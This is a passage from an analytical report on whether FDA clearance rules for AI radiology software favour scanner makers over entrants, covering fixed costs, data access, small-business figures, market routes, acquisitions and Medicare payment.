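These benefits go to any company with a cleared product. Aidoc's 35 authorisations cover only six product names, mostly triage software that the company has extended to one finding after another. The rules thus favour experienced applicants more than they favour scanner makers. Harrison.ai's petition would have widened the gap between first-time and experienced applicants, because only companies with a clearance could have skipped their next 510(k).

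### The quality system and other fixed costs

Manufacturers of every size must meet the same quality system requirements. A scanner maker already has auditors, complaint handling and recall procedures, so another software product adds work to an existing system. A start-up has to build that system before it has any income.

Fixed costs burden companies with few products the most. After Alshahrani merged successive versions of the same product, 386 of the 559 manufacturers (69%) had just one device. If basic quality and regulatory work cost $400,000 a year (an invented figure), a company with one product would have to recover all of it from that product. A company with ten products would have to recover $60,000 from each, even if each added $20,000 of work.

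The number of customers matters just as much. The illustrative budget for a first CADe product, part of which comes from FDA requirements, was about $1 million before fees. That is $20,000 per hospital if 50 hospitals buy the product, but $1,000 per hospital if 1,000 do.

This is probably the strongest argument that the requirements favour large companies, but it applies to any regulation with high fixed costs. The FDA could reduce costs for small companies without lowering its standards for evidence, for example by giving clearer advice on study design.

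### Raw data, patient images and machines in use

Scanner makers' advantage in access to raw data comes mostly from the market rather than from FDA requirements. The FDA requires a reconstruction product to work safely, but it does not require Siemens or GE to open their data formats to competitors. Open Recon and similar programmes make access easier, but on terms that the scanner maker sets.

Scanner makers have less of an advantage in obtaining patient images, because hospitals and imaging centres hold them. Companies such as Siemens have long research partnerships with hospitals, which probably make it easier to reach agreements to use images. But CuraCloud, a small company, obtained test scans from 296 facilities. DeepHealth may be better placed to get images than any scanner maker, since its parent company, RadNet, runs imaging centres.

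The FDA's evidence requirements do add to an entrant's work in one respect. GE can test its reconstruction on GE machines alone, while an entrant that wants to sell to every hospital needs images from many manufacturers' machines. SubtleHD's test data came from eight manufacturers. The entrant needs the wider test because it claims its software works across manufacturers, which gives it a larger potential market, but a small company has to pay for the test before it knows whether that market exists.

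The scanner makers' greatest asset may be the machines that hospitals already use. The makers can sell AI together with a new scanner, and their service staff already visit the hospital. The makers also decide when the scanner's software changes, so an entrant may have to retest its product on a competitor's schedule. No change to the 510(k) process would remove these advantages.

A large installed base also leaves room for entrants, because hospitals keep old scanners and buy from more than one company. When Subtle Medical launched its CT software, its chief product officer pointed to customers with several generations of scanners. These customers may find one enhancement product for all their machines more useful than excellent reconstruction on the newest one.

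### What the small-business figures show

Small businesses made up 51% of the companies that submitted 510(k)s in fiscal 2025 and 81% of those that submitted De Novo requests, according to the FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments FY2028-2032 (MDUFA VI)*. The FDA generally counts a company as small if it and its affiliates have annual sales of no more than $100 million. The figures cover all medical devices, so the share among imaging companies could differ.

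Submission figures show that small companies can reach the FDA in large numbers, but they leave out companies that gave up before submitting. Suppose 100 small companies and 50 large ones start developing a device, and half of the small companies run out of money before they submit while all the large ones continue. Small companies would then make up 50% of submitters, which is close to the actual share. The proportion would be the same if 50 small and 50 large companies had started and none had dropped out.

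The FDA's AI list has a similar gap because it includes only authorised products. It shows that 277 manufacturers, half of the total, have joined since the start of 2023, but not how many others tried. Refusals are rare in radiology, so if the requirements keep entrants out, this mostly happens before submission or through withdrawals. A company may also drop a difficult claim, get a simpler product cleared and appear on the list as a success.

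Small businesses make up a high share of De Novo submitters, possibly because they are more inventive, or possibly because large companies more often have a suitable predicate and so do not need the slower route. In either case, small companies introduce many of the new device types.

Review times could provide better evidence. Zapotoczny and colleagues found a median of 127 days for radiology AI devices, with the middle half taking between 84 and 197 days, but they did not compare types of company. The FDA has the records for a fair comparison, which would look at products with the same product code, separate first submissions from later ones, and check whether entrants had longer holds or withdrew more often than scanner makers.

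The agency also plans to let US small businesses have their annual registration fee waived without proving financial hardship, starting in fiscal 2028. At 2027 rates, this would cut the first-year fees for a 510(k) from $20,948 to $7,163. Some entrants might not get the waiver, because the FDA describes it as being for US companies that file US tax returns. Zapotoczny and colleagues found that US-based companies developed only 49% of the AI devices on the 2024 list.

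### Routes into the market

Entrants depend on scanner makers to very different degrees, according to what they sell.

| Route | Example | What the entrant needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancement of finished images | Subtle Medical | Tests on many makers' images | Scanner updates can change the input |
| Analysis sold through a platform | Aidoc | Connections to hospital IT systems | Hospitals may want only a few suppliers |
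| A new scanner | Hyperfine | Hardware, production and repairs as well as software | High cost before the first sale |
| Software on another company's scanner | Subtle Medical with Siemens | Its own FDA clearance and Siemens's approval | Works only on the models Siemens supports |
| Sale to a scanner maker | Caption Health, MIM Software | A product that the buyer wants | Loss of independence |

Subtle Medical has shown that the first route can support a lasting business. In June 2026 the FDA cleared the company's first CT product, its eleventh cleared product, according to Imaging Technology News' *Subtle Medical Gets FDA Clearance for CT Image Enhancement Software* (2026). The company says its technology is used on more than 1,300 scanners worldwide. That shows demand but not profit, and one company's success doesn't show how many similar companies failed.

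Analysis companies face a different obstacle, because separate AI tools are awkward to use together. Imaging Technology News' *Taming AI Sprawl in Radiology* (2026) describes a radiologist reading a chest CT with three AI tools. One writes its findings into the image archive, another puts a risk score in its own worklist and the third needs a separate login. Each also has its own definition of "urgent". A platform that brings such tools together makes them easier to use and gives a small company access to hospitals it could not reach alone. But the platform's owner decides which products to offer and on what terms. Aidoc, itself an entrant, has its own platform, so entrants as well as established companies can control this access.

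Hyperfine took the most independent route by making its own scanner, a portable MRI machine for the brain. It uses neural networks to improve the noisy images that the machine's very weak magnet produces. Because it controls the raw data, it needs nobody's permission to change the reconstruction. RT Medical credits it with 13 authorisations, probably in large part for new versions of the same scanner. Although the scanner is unusual, the FDA's rules did not require a new device class for it, because Hyperfine could compare it with earlier MRI scanners. Making its own scanner also means that Hyperfine has to persuade hospitals to buy a machine, which is harder than persuading them to try a program.

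Licensing software to a scanner maker would avoid that expense. Subtle Medical's arrangement with Siemens is a close example, although its commercial terms are not public. Subtle Medical kept selling its software for other makers' machines, so it depended less on Siemens than a company selling only through Siemens would.

Larger companies eventually buy many entrants. GE HealthCare has bought Caption Health, MIM Software and the brain-imaging company icometrix, according to RT Medical. Philips bought DiA Analysis and TomTec, and Canon bought Vital Images and Olea. GE completed the MIM purchase in April 2024, Radiology Business reported. In June 2026 the FDA cleared a new version of MIM's software for outlining organs before radiotherapy, this time under GE's name and with a PCCP, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Clearance to GE HealthCare's AI-Enabled Auto-Contouring Software*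 (2026).

Such purchases suggest that the requirements did not stop Caption Health or MIM from getting products cleared, and the prospect of a sale may help start-ups raise money. But a small company may also sell because it cannot afford a sales force or the next round of tests. A clearance adds to the company's value because a change of owner does not by itself require a new 510(k), so the buyer can keep selling the cleared product. Some buyers do not make scanners, such as DeepHealth, which has acquired iCAD and Quibim as well as Gleamer.

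### Payment after clearance

FDA clearance allows a company to sell its software but does not oblige insurers to pay for it. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older and disabled Americans, generally pays for a scan and its interpretation, whether or not the hospital used AI. A few products, such as HeartFlow's blood-flow analysis, have their own billing codes. For most others, the hospital has to cover the cost from savings or additional patients.

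This makes enhancement software easier to sell than detection software. In AIRS Medical's example, SwiftMR shortened a brain examination from 15 minutes to 9. A scanner that does 20 such examinations a day would save two hours, enough for four more half-hour appointments. Over 250 working days, the hospital could bill for 1,000 more scans if it had enough patients and staff. Detection software that finds a few more cancers may help patients more, but it doesn't bring the hospital comparable income.

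Radiology Business reported in April 2026 that some experts think AI is not economically viable unless it replaces at least some radiologists. A triage product cannot do this because FDA rules don't allow it to remove scans from the radiologist's queue.

Scanner makers can avoid part of the payment problem by including the software in the price of a scanner. The hospital then pays for the software from its equipment budget, perhaps without comparing it with other products. An entrant usually has to charge separately, often every year, and show that its software is worth the money.

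Medicare and the FDA proposed faster coverage for breakthrough radiology devices in April 2026, according to Radiology Business. This could help Aidoc and Harrison.ai, whose report-drafting products both have the breakthrough designation, once the FDA authorises them. It could also reward the first company in a new class, which the De Novo pathway does not do. It would do little for an ordinary noise filter or another triage product in a crowded class, since these are unlikely to qualify for the designation. Coverage also doesn't determine how much Medicare will pay.

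A pilot programme brings developers of novel devices together with the FDA and Medicare while the developers are still designing their studies. The draft fee agreement for 2028 to 2032 would make it permanent. A reader study may satisfy the FDA that software helps radiologists, while Medicare may want evidence that patients benefit. A small company that learns this early could plan one study for both. Otherwise, it may have to pay for a second study after clearance, before it has much income.
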